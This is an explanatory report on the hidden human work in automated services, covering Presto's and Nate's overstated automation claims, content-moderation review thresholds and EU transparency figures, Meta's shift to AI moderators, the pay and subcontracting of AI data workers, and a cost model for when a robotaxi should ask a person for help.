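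The improved version reduced the work less than one might expect. If entering an order takes a minute, a worker who enters every order can handle 60 an hour. If 30 percent go through without help, the same worker can cover about 86. That is a useful saving, but people would still enter 70 percent of orders, far more than if they dealt only with exceptions.

Presto's later chief executive, Lefevre, argued in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* that the workers were part of the problem. They stepped in too often, he said, so the software never had to deal with unusual orders and couldn't learn from them. His argument has some merit, since a worker who takes over at the first hesitation never finds out whether the software would have got the order right. But Presto could have found out without serving anyone the wrong meal, by having the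 software record the order it would have placed and comparing it with the one the worker entered. Letting the software make mistakes is cheaper for Presto because customers and restaurant staff have to correct them.

### Nate's shopping app

Nate was a start-up that promised its app could buy anything from any online shop with one tap. It said its software would choose the size, fill in the address and card details, and confirm the purchase. Its founder, Albert Saniger, now faces criminal charges and a civil suit in New York over what he told investors about the software. He has pleaded not guilty, and the details that follow are the authorities' allegations.

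According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked Saniger in early 2020 how often a human had to step in. He answered that success ranged "from 93% to 97%" on the automated part, and was above 99 percent for Nate's target customers and websites. At the time, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were placing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021, an employee told him the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month, Nate completed a funding round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

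Investors who tried the app saw it work. The SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and gave them a list of potential investors whose later orders they should complete promptly. Investors therefore could not tell from a successful demonstration whether the purchases were automated. They would have needed logs showing who or what had completed each order.

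The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff the data was a "trade secret". Waymo also called its request rate a trade secret, which is not evidence of wrongdoing. Outsiders can't tell from the phrase alone whether a company is withholding a number because it is valuable or because it is embarrassing.

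Nate did eventually automate a significant share of its orders. In autumn 2021, before the holiday season, its engineers built "bots", simple programs that follow a fixed series of steps on a particular website. The SEC still regards Nate's claims as false, because Nate had told investors that its neural networks could understand websites as people do. A bot works only on sites that engineers have prepared it for, and Saniger had warned in his own investor presentation that bots crash whenever a shop changes its design. If bots had replaced the contractors, Nate would therefore still have needed engineers to repair the bots.

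The Information published doubts about Nate's use of AI in June 2022. Nate failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. It had raised more than $42 million in total (SEC, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, 2025), and investors lost nearly all of it.

Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and is free on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The criminal charges are securities fraud and wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026 and that a conference in the criminal case was due on 5 November.

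### What the authorities objected to

Quinn Emanuel considers Nate the first case about false AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 for claiming AI abilities that the SEC found they didn't have. The former head of Kubient, an advertising technology company, pleaded guilty in a case over invented results for its fraud-detection software, and a court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. These three cases didn't depend on hidden workers, but as at Presto, the offence was misleading investors about the technology.

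The required level of fault also varies. The SEC needed to show only negligence for the main violation it found at Presto, while its complaint against Saniger alleges that he knew his statements were false or recklessly ignored the truth. A conviction would therefore be little guide to the legal risk for a company that publishes a careless automation rate in good faith, and an acquittal wouldn't remove that risk.

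None of these cases makes it illegal to have people help run an automated service. Presto could lawfully have sold the same product as remote order-taking with help from speech recognition. Restaurants might well have bought it, since it freed their own staff from taking most orders, but investors would probably have paid less for a company whose labour costs rose with every order.

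## When does content moderation pass a decision to a person?

Social media platforms pass a post to a person mainly when their software can't determine whether it breaks the rules. Each platform decides how much uncertainty is enough to require a person. The European Union requires the largest platforms, unlike Presto or Nate, to publish figures on this. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. That percentage is a poor measure of how much work people still do.

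### One post from upload to appeal

Suppose somebody posts a photo of a classmate with an insulting caption. A classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, estimates how likely the post is to break the rule against bullying. The platform automatically removes the post if this score is above an upper cut-off and leaves it up if the score is below a lower one. If the score is between the two, the post goes into a queue for human review, along with posts that users have reported. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes this process at Facebook, where software may remove a post that almost certainly breaks the rules and otherwise ranks it for the review teams.

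A robotaxi can stand still until an agent answers, but a post that stays up while it waits for review keeps gaining readers, so the order of the queue matters. Meta ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules. Suppose one post has a 30 percent chance of breaking the rules and will reach 50,000 more people, while an equally serious one has a 90 percent chance and will reach 200. Reviewers should see the 30 percent post first, although the software is less sure about it, because its expected number of harmful views is 15,000, compared with 180 for the other.

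The classmate's photo goes to a reviewer who knows the language and the subject. According to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), a person often has to review bullying because it depends on the relationship between the people involved. If the reviewer can't decide either, they can escalate the case to specialists on Meta's operations or policy teams.

Users can appeal to the platform, and in the EU they can also take a dispute to an independent body. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It also hears complaints about posts that a platform left up.

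Some posts never reach a reviewer. In March 2020, Facebook warned that it was short of moderators and that nobody would look at some of the posts users reported. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that three years later the company was still turning away reports that its software rated lower risk, telling users it had too many to review.

### How the cut-offs trade errors against hours

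If a platform receives 10 million posts a day and 1 percent fall between the two cut-offs, reviewers have to check 100,000 posts a day. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 833 hours. If reviewers spend six hours of each shift on posts and work five days a week, the platform needs just under 200 of them. Halving the number of posts between the cut-offs would cut the work to about 417 hours a day, if the remaining posts still average 30 seconds each.

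What this does to errors depends on which cut-off moves. The table gives an invented breakdown of the 100,000 posts.

| Software's estimate that a post breaks the rules | Posts per day | Posts that really do |
|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 30–70% | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| 70–90% | 20,000 | 16,000 |

If the platform raises the lower cut-off from 10 to 30 percent, it leaves up 10,000 violations a day that a careful reviewer would have caught. If it instead lowers the upper cut-off from 90 to 30 percent, it removes 19,000 harmless posts. Either change saves 417 hours of review. At $10 an hour, the platform saves about 42 cents for each missed violation or 22 cents for each wrongful removal, while users bear most of the harm.

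A better classifier could also halve the number of posts sent to human reviewers, by giving more posts a score close to 0 or 100 percent. This would save reviewers' time without adding errors. As with robotaxi requests, a fall in human reviews alone doesn't show whether the software improved.

A platform can reasonably set different cut-offs for different rules, because a missed threat of violence may do far more damage than missed spam. It might send a post to a reviewer when the estimated chance that it is a threat is 5 percent, but leave a post alone when the estimated chance that it is spam is 40 percent.

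Staffing matters as much as the settings. If the platform in the example has only 700 reviewer-hours, 16,000 posts a day go without a decision. The effect on those posts is the same as if the company had raised its lower cut-off.

### What platforms report in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to report regularly on their moderation. TikTok's figure of 94.1 percent automated covers only removals, so it leaves out every post that a person reviewed and kept. The other 5.9 percent comes to about 6.1 million removals in six months, or about 13 per working day for each of the 3,738 moderators TikTok reported for the EU. At 30 seconds each, those 13 would take less than seven minutes. Even if a typical video takes much longer, moderators must spend most of their time on other work, such as appeals and posts they leave up.

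The automated share of removals also hardly changes when the amount of human work changes. Suppose the platform in the example removes another 500,000 posts a day automatically, many of them spam. Its reviewers remove 41,000, so 92.4 percent of removals are automatic. If the company then halves the reviewers' work by raising the lower cut-off, the reviewers remove 31,000 posts and the automated share rises only to 94.2 percent.

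Error rates are just as easy to misread, because companies use different denominators to calculate them. The Meta figures below come from the company's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The TikTok figures come from TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026) and Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

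| Platform and period | Stated errors | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, mid-2026 | About 9% | Content it acted against |
| Instagram, mid-2026 | About 8% | Content it acted against |
| Facebook and Instagram, late 2025 | Under 0.1% | Everything people posted |
| TikTok in the EU, first half of 2025 | 0.8% | Its systems' moderation decisions |
| TikTok in the EU, second half of 2025 | 2.4% | Automated removals |
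| TikTok worldwide, late 2025 | 4.8% reinstated | Removed videos |

Meta's 9 percent is a share of removals and its 0.1 percent is a share of all posts, so the two figures are compatible. If a platform removes a little under 1 percent of all posts and about one removal in ten is wrong, it wrongly removes a little under 0.1 percent of all posts. Even that small share amounts to many posts, because Meta's users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter. *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, from the news aggregator Particle, put wrongful removals in the third quarter of 2025 at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than 570,000 a day across the two.

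TikTok reinstated 4.8 percent of removed videos worldwide, twice the error rate it reported for automated removals in the EU. The gap doesn't prove that the EU figure is too low, because that figure includes comments and excludes removals by people. But reinstatements probably undercount errors, since many users never contest a removal.

Appeals to outside bodies are rarer still. Davies (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe received just over 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about one every 22 minutes. TikTok alone removed 112 million items in six months of that year. People who appeal to an outside body are unlikely to be typical, so the share of disputes they win can't be used as the platform's error rate.

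Platforms have the fewest moderators for languages with few speakers. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and eight for Croatian, who also handled Serbian posts, according to Euronews (2024). It had none for Maltese or Irish. TikTok claimed to cover at least one official language of every EU member state, which can still be true because English is an official language in Malta and Ireland. Six people are only enough to keep one on duty around the clock, so if two urgent Estonian posts arrive at night, one has to wait.

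### Why comparisons between platforms often fail

Formats and reporting periods used to differ between platforms. A common European Commission template has applied since July 2025, and platforms published the first reports using it in February 2026.

The template doesn't define what counts as a violation. Maynard points out in *Building a Cross-Platform DSA View* that each platform defines categories such as hate speech by its own policies. A platform with a narrow definition will therefore report fewer violations than a stricter one with identical posts. The template does add two measures of automated detection, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software finds. Recall is the more useful addition because none of the error rates in the table counts missed violations, and a platform could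 reach nearly perfect precision by removing only the most blatant posts.

Even one platform's figures may not be comparable over time. TikTok's removals in the EU rose from 27.8 million in the first half of 2025 to 112 million in the second, but the two totals are not comparable because only the second includes comments. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram's data, tests whether figures are comparable across periods separately from whether the numbers in a single report agree. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) has a different problem, because Meta could not always separate Facebook's data from that of its other services.

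Maynard is right to treat the figures as the companies' own, though his statement that no outside auditor checks them needs some qualification. KPMG notes that the largest platforms must undergo a yearly external audit of their compliance with the DSA, but an auditor can find that a company has met its reporting duties without recounting its removals.

The number of appeals depends partly on how easy it is to appeal. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and challenging its decisions do not meet the DSA's requirements, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. If that is correct, a low number of appeals against Meta's decisions is weak evidence that users are satisfied with them.

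### Fewer removals, then fewer reviewers

In January 2025, Meta announced steps to allow more speech. In a separate change, it then concentrated its automated searches on illegal content and the most severe violations, which amounts to raising the cut-offs for milder violations. The effects of the two changes are easy to confuse. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claims that enforcement mistakes in the United States had since fallen by more than 75 percent.

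The number of mistakes can fall without decisions becoming more accurate. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, it can cut its mistakes by 75 percent by removing only 250 posts with the same accuracy. More posts that break the rules would then stay up. Meta tracks these through prevalence, its estimate of the share of viewed content that breaks its rules, and it reported little change in most categories.

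The second change is in who reviews doubtful posts. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside contractors and use more advanced AI for work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content. It said people would still make the riskiest decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that Meta didn't say how many contractors would lose their work.

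Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that large language models, the software behind chatbots, had already replaced half of all requests for human review. For some types of content, Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said Meta mainly wanted to save billions of dollars to help fund its AI investments. Meta denied this and said it was improving quality.

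If models handle half the requests, they may not save half the reviewers' time. Suppose half of the 100,000 posts in the earlier example take 10 seconds each and the other half take 50, which keeps the average at 30. If the models take over the easy half, the reviewers' work falls by only a sixth, from 833 hours to 694. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, the models take posts out of the queue when Meta is sure there is no violation, so they handle at least some of the easy cases. To save billions, they would have to take many slower cases too.

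Meta's evidence for better quality is mixed. In one test, an AI system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Heise reports much smaller average gains, with the models making 13 percent fewer errors than people and finding 10 percent more violations. If human reviewers got 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the models would get 87 wrong. The average improvement is small enough that the models could still do worse than people in some languages or on some kinds of speech.

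In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to deploy a system only after it has consistently outperformed the existing methods, judged against the decisions of Meta's most experienced reviewers. Some employees told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked harmless posts and that Meta lacked good enough measures of their performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

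The results published since then slightly favour Meta. Instagram's precision rose from above 87 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92 percent in mid-2026, while Facebook's stayed just above 90 percent. The prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in the six months to June, and Meta attributes the fall to language models. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to world events.

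These measurements depend on how a sample of posts is labelled. Meta has said that an earlier rise in measured nudity on Instagram appeared to come from better training of reviewers, which changed how they labelled the sample. It has also begun to use AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models moderate the posts and label the sample, they may miss the same violations, such as sarcastic threats, and the measured prevalence would then be too low.

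The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, sees benefits in the change. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the new systems could spare reviewers some of the worst material and improve moderation in neglected languages. Meta says the systems cover the languages of 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. But the Board's co-chairs warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and ask Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. This is the right request, because a failure in one small country would barely change an average across billions of posts.

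TikTok cut its moderators for the EU by 41 percent, from 6,354 in its October 2024 report to 3,738 in its August 2026 update, although it added 64 in the latest half year. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* suggested early in the decline that TikTok was relying more on AI. TikTok's stated accuracy fell from 99.2 percent to 97.6 percent between the two halves of 2025, but the addition of comments could explain the drop as easily as the loss of moderators.

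### Pay, quotas and the cost of passing a case upward

Meta's *Hard Questions* (2018) acknowledges that reviewers sometimes have to look at disturbing or violent content, and says that Meta shares little about where they work, partly to protect them from attack. Much of what outsiders know about how the work harms reviewers therefore comes from lawsuits. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle *Scola v. Facebook*, a class action by American moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other injuries. In a Kenyan case against Meta and a contractor, lawyers filed medical reports in 2024 that diagnosed more than 140 former moderators with PTSD. These moderators had joined a lawsuit, so the diagnoses can't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general, but they show that the harm is not limited to a few people.

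Pay is low for work with such risks. The Verge reported in 2019 that moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix earned $28,800 a year and had an accuracy target of 95 percent.

Targets like this can discourage reviewers from escalating hard cases. Suppose a reviewer must handle 800 posts in a shift, at 30 seconds each, and needs three minutes to write up a case for a specialist. Escalating ten posts would leave the reviewer 50 short of the quota. Guessing on all ten would take no extra time and produce about five errors, or 0.6 percent of the day's decisions, which would hardly affect whether the reviewer meets a 95 percent accuracy target. The reviewer does better by guessing, even though these are the ten posts where a specialist would help most. A company could remove the penalty by leaving escalated cases out of the quota.

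Reviewing can be faster when moderators don't have to record their reasons, but errors can then be harder to correct. In a case about a post that two reviewers had wrongly removed, Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't require moderators to record reasons for a decision beyond classifying the post, and it couldn't explain why either reviewer had made the mistake. Without recorded reasons, whoever handles an appeal has to start again, and the company can't tell whether the reviewer misread the post, misunderstood the rule or rushed.

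Language models could make an unchanged quota harder to meet. In the example where they take over the 10-second posts, the remaining posts take 50 seconds each, so a reviewer can handle 72 an hour instead of 120. Those posts are also more likely to break the rules, so reviewers may see more disturbing material per hour unless the software also takes over enough of the graphic content.

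## How much human work goes into training and checking AI models?

People also helped train the language models that are now taking over moderators' easier decisions. Companies that sell this data labour and related services took in somewhere between $8 billion and $15 billion in 2024, but nobody has a reliable count of the workers. Their pay ranges from about a dollar an hour for some annotators in Kenya to an advertised $400 an hour for American lawyers.

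### What data workers produce

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Labelling images and sensor data | Drawing a box around every cyclist in a video from a car's camera |
| Writing model answers | Writing the reply a chatbot should give to a question about a missed dose of medicine |
| Ranking outputs | Reading two summaries of the same article and choosing the better one |
| Red-teaming | Trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, and recording what worked |
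| Expert grading | Listing what a good answer to a tax question must contain, and marking a model's answers against the list |
| Recording demonstrations for robots | Guiding a robot arm through folding a shirt, or cooking with a camera strapped to one's head |
| Auditing deployed systems | Checking whether a chatbot already in public use gives accurate answers |

Labels work as an answer key. The software guesses what an image contains, and the training process adjusts the software whenever the guess differs from the label. More than 50,000 people tagged 14 million images for ImageNet, the database that revealed the potential of modern image recognition in the early 2010s, according to *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025).

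Ranking suits tasks that have no single right answer. The developer trains a second model on thousands of choices people made between two replies, so that it learns to predict which reply a person would prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give replies that the second model rates highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Some data are created only because developers want them. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Wilson, Mair and colleagues give the example of Ego4D, for which 923 people recorded 3,670 hours of video from their own point of view, an average of about four hours each. They also surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025. Of these workers, 120 labelled data, 67 moderated content and 52 cleaned data, so many did more than one kind of work.

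Tubaro and colleagues sort data work into preparation, verification and "impersonation", in which a person does the job when the algorithm fails. Impersonation is live work, like entering orders for Presto. All the tasks in the table are preparation or verification.

### Paying before the machine needs help

A labelled image can help train the software used by every car in the fleet, as well as next year's version, while a remote agent's answer helps one car at one junction. Suppose it costs $50,000 to label enough images of a new kind of roadworks barrier. That cost is the same for 100 cars as for 10,000, but the cost of answering live requests about the barrier grows with the number of cars.

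Labels become less useful when a company changes its cameras or a city changes its signs. An error in the instructions to labellers could also affect the whole fleet, whereas a remote agent who misreads a barrier affects only one car.

No machine has to stop and wait for a label, so a developer can send the work wherever labour is cheapest and doesn't need spare staff for busy periods. A robotaxi company pays its agents while they wait for requests, but a platform that pays by the task doesn't pay workers for that time. Tubaro and colleagues found that Argentine workers mostly kept other sources of income, partly because they couldn't count on enough tasks. In Brazil, more than a quarter of workers started work in the early hours of the morning, because new tasks appear during business hours in the clients' time zones.

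### How a remote agent's answer becomes training data

Suppose a film crew's lorries block a robotaxi's lane. The car stops and proposes a path, which a remote agent changes. The company saves the agent's path with the car's sensor data. Once it has enough similar cases, it retrains the software and installs the new version in every car. The next car to meet a row of lorries may then get past without requesting help.

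Motional wrote to Senator Markey that reviewed path plans "can become high-confidence training data" meant to reduce the need for help across the fleet.

This doesn't show how well the loop works. Motional didn't say how many plans it uses for training or how much they help. The share of its requests that involve stationary obstacles may have fallen more because of ordinary engineering than because of agents' answers. To find out, Motional could train one version of its software with the session data and one without, then compare how often each requests help on the same roads.

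Other companies use their sessions differently. May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into simulations to train its human agents. It doesn't keep the raw data streamed to an agent after the session ends, but the vehicle's log records what the agent proposed. Aurora also uses its recordings to update its internal policies.

The loop should work fastest on common requests. In a fleet that drives four million miles a week, a request that occurs once every 1,000 miles yields 4,000 examples a week, while one that occurs once every ten million miles yields about 21 a year. Common requests therefore tend to disappear first, which leaves the agents with unusual ones that may take longer to answer.

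At 30 seconds each, answering the 4,000 common requests takes 33 hours a week. That costs about $94,000 a year at $54 an hour. Spending $50,000 on labelling and retraining would pay for itself in a little over six months if it eliminated these requests.

The loop also misses errors that a car makes with full confidence, because they trigger no request for help. Finding them takes other data work, such as checking recordings of drives that seemed to go well.

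### How large the industry is

Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), funded by the data company Scale AI, estimates the industry's worldwide revenue in 2024 at $8.2 billion to $15.1 billion. The lower figure is the sum of known companies' published revenue, so it leaves out firms that don't publish theirs. The higher figure is an average of market researchers' estimates.

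These researchers evidently disagree about what to count. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* cites a forecast of $10.2 billion for 2034, which is less than the higher estimate for a decade earlier. Even that higher estimate is much smaller than the $580 billion that Wilson and colleagues say the world was expected to invest in data centres in 2025.

Counting the people who do this work is harder. Oxford Economics estimates that about 200,000 people in the United States earned some income from the industry in 2024, and that the industry also supported 9,000 full-time jobs. It extrapolated from Scale AI's own data to the whole market and adjusted for people who work on several platforms.

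Most of these people don't work full time. In a survey of 914 American annotators on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, more than half worked under 20 hours a week, and the average was probably about 19. If all 200,000 had worked that much for 50 weeks, the industry's American revenue of roughly $3.8 billion would come to only $20 an hour, before the companies paid for software and managers. So either pay was far below the rates companies now advertise, or most of the 200,000 worked much less than the people who answered the survey.

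No comparable global estimate exists. Tubaro and colleagues point out that the World Bank's research on online work doesn't separate data work from skilled freelancing such as programming. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.9 million Kenyans do digital labour, but digital labour includes far more than training AI.

Companies' own numbers need similar care. Mercor recruits specialists to train and test models for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid". Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, puts the pool at over 30,000.

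Mercor's reported payments to contractors suggest that the smaller number is closer to the active workforce. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's report that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Contractors would therefore have received roughly $410 million, or $82 each over six months if there were five million of them. At $50 an hour, $410 million would pay for about 16,000 people working 20 hours a week over the same period. The five million presumably includes many who have signed up but do little or no paid work.

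### From a dollar an hour to $400

In Wilson and colleagues' Kenyan survey, the most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. About half of the workers worked 40 to 60 hours a week. At those hours, the most common pay comes to between about 80 cents and $1.70 an hour. The researchers recruited through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective, so dissatisfied workers may be overrepresented. But *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported similar hourly pay among workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic.

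Advertised rates at the other end of the market are far higher. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 open roles on 5 December, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* compares what platforms offer US residents for work in law, medicine and finance, including $300 an hour from Surge AI and $24 from Volga Partners. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) is the source for the $400 rate, at which a lawyer would earn a typical Kenyan annotator's monthly pay in under 40 minutes.

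| Workers | Period | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuelans on online platforms | 2021–22 | $70 a month on average |
| Brazilians on online platforms | 2023 | $112 a month on average, or about $1.70 an hour |
| Kenyans in the survey | December 2025 | Most often $200–300 a month |
| Americans training Google's AI through Appen | 2023 | $14.50 an hour, up from $10 |
| All kinds of work, advertised | December 2026 | Median of $50 an hour |
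| Law, medicine and finance, advertised to US residents | December 2026 | $24–300 an hour, depending on the platform |
| American lawyers, advertised | October 2026 | $400 an hour |

The last three rows list offers rather than earnings, and an advert doesn't show how many hours of work a person will get. Only 18 percent of the listed jobs are open worldwide, so few of these roles are available to the workers in the first three rows.

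Education explains only part of the gap. Nearly two thirds of the Venezuelans whom Tubaro and colleagues surveyed had a university degree, often in a technical subject. Yet Venezuelans have a reputation for accepting even captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, at $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. At ten seconds each, that is 18 to 54 cents an hour. Clients often reserve the best-paid tasks for people in particular countries, especially those in North America.

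### How subcontracting hides the work

A model developer usually buys data from a vendor. Some vendors employ people in offices, while others run platforms that pay individuals by the task. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most workers use global pay-by-task platforms, which treat them as independent "work providers". The developer may never learn the workers' names, and the workers may not know whose model they are training. Some Venezuelan workers research their clients to figure out what the clients want.

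Silva, writing for the research organisation SOMO, used public sources to trace at least 30 vendors that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them. The true number is probably higher, because the companies disclose little. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta all refused to name the annotation services they used to develop their models.

One company in the chain sets the budget and another sets the workers' pay. Workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division, presumably Waymo, told Equal Times that Scale AI paid them less than the legal minimum wage. Scale AI told SOMO that its contractors choose their own hours and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum. A robotaxi can depend on Filipino workers for both its training data and its remote assistance, but the company's count of remote agents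 doesn't include the data labellers.

Vendors have little power over their largest customers. Google accounted for about 30 percent of Appen's revenue when it ended its contract with the company in 2024, a year after American workers on the project won the pay rise shown in the table. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and the timing doesn't prove it was reacting to the rise. But other vendors could see how much business they might lose.

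American courts are considering whether these workers are independent contractors. Clarkson Law Firm filed class actions in California against Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that both companies misclassified employees as contractors and failed to pay them the minimum wage, overtime or anything for training time. Scale AI has agreed to pay $12.5 million over misclassification claims while denying liability, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The settlement does not decide whether the workers were employees. Mercor faces a similar suit, filed in Texas in May 2026, and wants the court to send it to arbitration, according to Morse (2026), *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*. Arbitration would usually keep most of the evidence private.

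### What AI-generated labels have replaced

Models now produce much of the data that other models learn from. Wilson and colleagues report that about 40 percent of the roughly ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, used to pretrain Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic. Models can also label simple text cheaply. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) cites researchers who spent $104 on model fees for a large annotation project. The paper cautions that AI companies currently sell these services at a loss, so the price may understate the cost.

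The comparison is worse for people when careless work is counted. The study had to discard the answers of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers but still pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $41 to $93. Local students cost $69 per 100 labels and got 81 percent right, compared with 69 percent for crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English. Counting the discarded work, 100 correct labels cost about $136 from the crowdworkers and $85 from the students. The student sample was too small to show that students were more accurate, but low pay per label doesn't guarantee cheap data.

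People still did most of the industry's work in 2025, according to Oxford Economics, particularly where errors have serious consequences, as in medical imaging and self-driving cars. Experts increasingly write material that software can reuse. Once a lawyer has written a checklist for a good contract, a model can grade thousands of drafts against it. Some researchers expect simulated workplaces to replace human feedback in some areas. In these simulations, a model practises tasks and the software checks the results. In July 2026, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, which builds them. People still have to decide what counts as success in each simulation, but each decision can guide a very large amount of training.

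Mercor's revenue rose by 70 percent in a year, so models have not ended the demand for human experts. But revenue is a poor guide to the amount of human work. The $410 million that Mercor paid its contractors would pay for about eight million hours at $50 an hour, but more than 200 million at $2. If developers replace low-paid annotators with models and spend the savings on specialists, the industry could grow while people work fewer hours in total.

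### Are these good jobs?

The argument for data work is that it is often better than the other options available. Venezuela's average wage was about $138 a month when Tubaro and colleagues surveyed workers there, and even the smallest online tasks compared well with local jobs because they paid in dollars. Three quarters of the Venezuelans surveyed relied on data work as their main income. In Kenya, where Wilson and colleagues cite a youth unemployment rate of 67 percent, the alternative may be no job. Of the American annotators whom Oxford Economics surveyed, 91 percent said flexibility had attracted them. But that survey covered only people on Scale AI's platform, so it provides little evidence about workers in Nairobi or people who had already quit.

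Critics reply that companies profit from this lack of alternatives. Wilson and colleagues argue that unemployment creates a surplus of workers, which weakens their bargaining power. Sixty of the Kenyans they surveyed saw graphic content every day, yet those with more exposure didn't earn more. Koebler (2026) describes in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* how Kenyan workers have formed the Data Labelers Association to fight low pay. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former outsourcing workers are seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions.

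Both sides can be right, because a job can improve someone's life and still pay far less than the buyer could easily afford. At $1.15 an hour, a label that takes 30 seconds costs about one cent in wages. Doubling the pay would add roughly $10,000 per million labels, a small sum for a company developing a leading model, so cost alone is a weak defence of such low wages.

A single vendor or country finds it harder to raise pay, because the customer can move the work elsewhere. Mercor's forecasts also suggest that contractors will receive a smaller share of its revenue. It expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 percent in 2030. If contractors remain its main direct cost, their share would fall from about two thirds to less than half.

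## When should a system ask for help, and why might a firm set the bar too high?

A system should ask a person for help when the expected reduction in harm is worth more than the help costs. But the firm that sets the escalation threshold usually pays for all the help and bears only part of the harm. This gives the firm a reason to set the threshold too high, although other pressures can push the threshold too low.

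### The rule

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a junction where a parked lorry hides part of the traffic light. Let *p* be the chance of a harmful error if the car acts alone, *q* the chance if a person helps, *L* the loss from such an error, and *c* the cost of help, including the delay. Acting alone has an expected cost of *pL*. Asking has an expected cost of *qL* + *c*, because the person may also get it wrong. The car should therefore ask when

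(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*

which is the same as asking whenever *p* is above the threshold

*p\** = *q* + *c*/*L*

At the $32 an hour estimated above for Waymo's mix of staff, 30 seconds of an agent's time costs 27 cents. Standing still for 30 seconds may cost another 20 cents in lost fares, so $0.50 is a reasonable round figure for *c*. Suppose a harmful error costs $10,000 and still happens in one of every 10,000 cases when an agent helps, so *q* is 0.0001. The threshold is then 0.0001 + 0.50/10,000 = 0.00015. The car should ask for help if acting alone would cause a harmful error in more than about one of every 6,700 cases.

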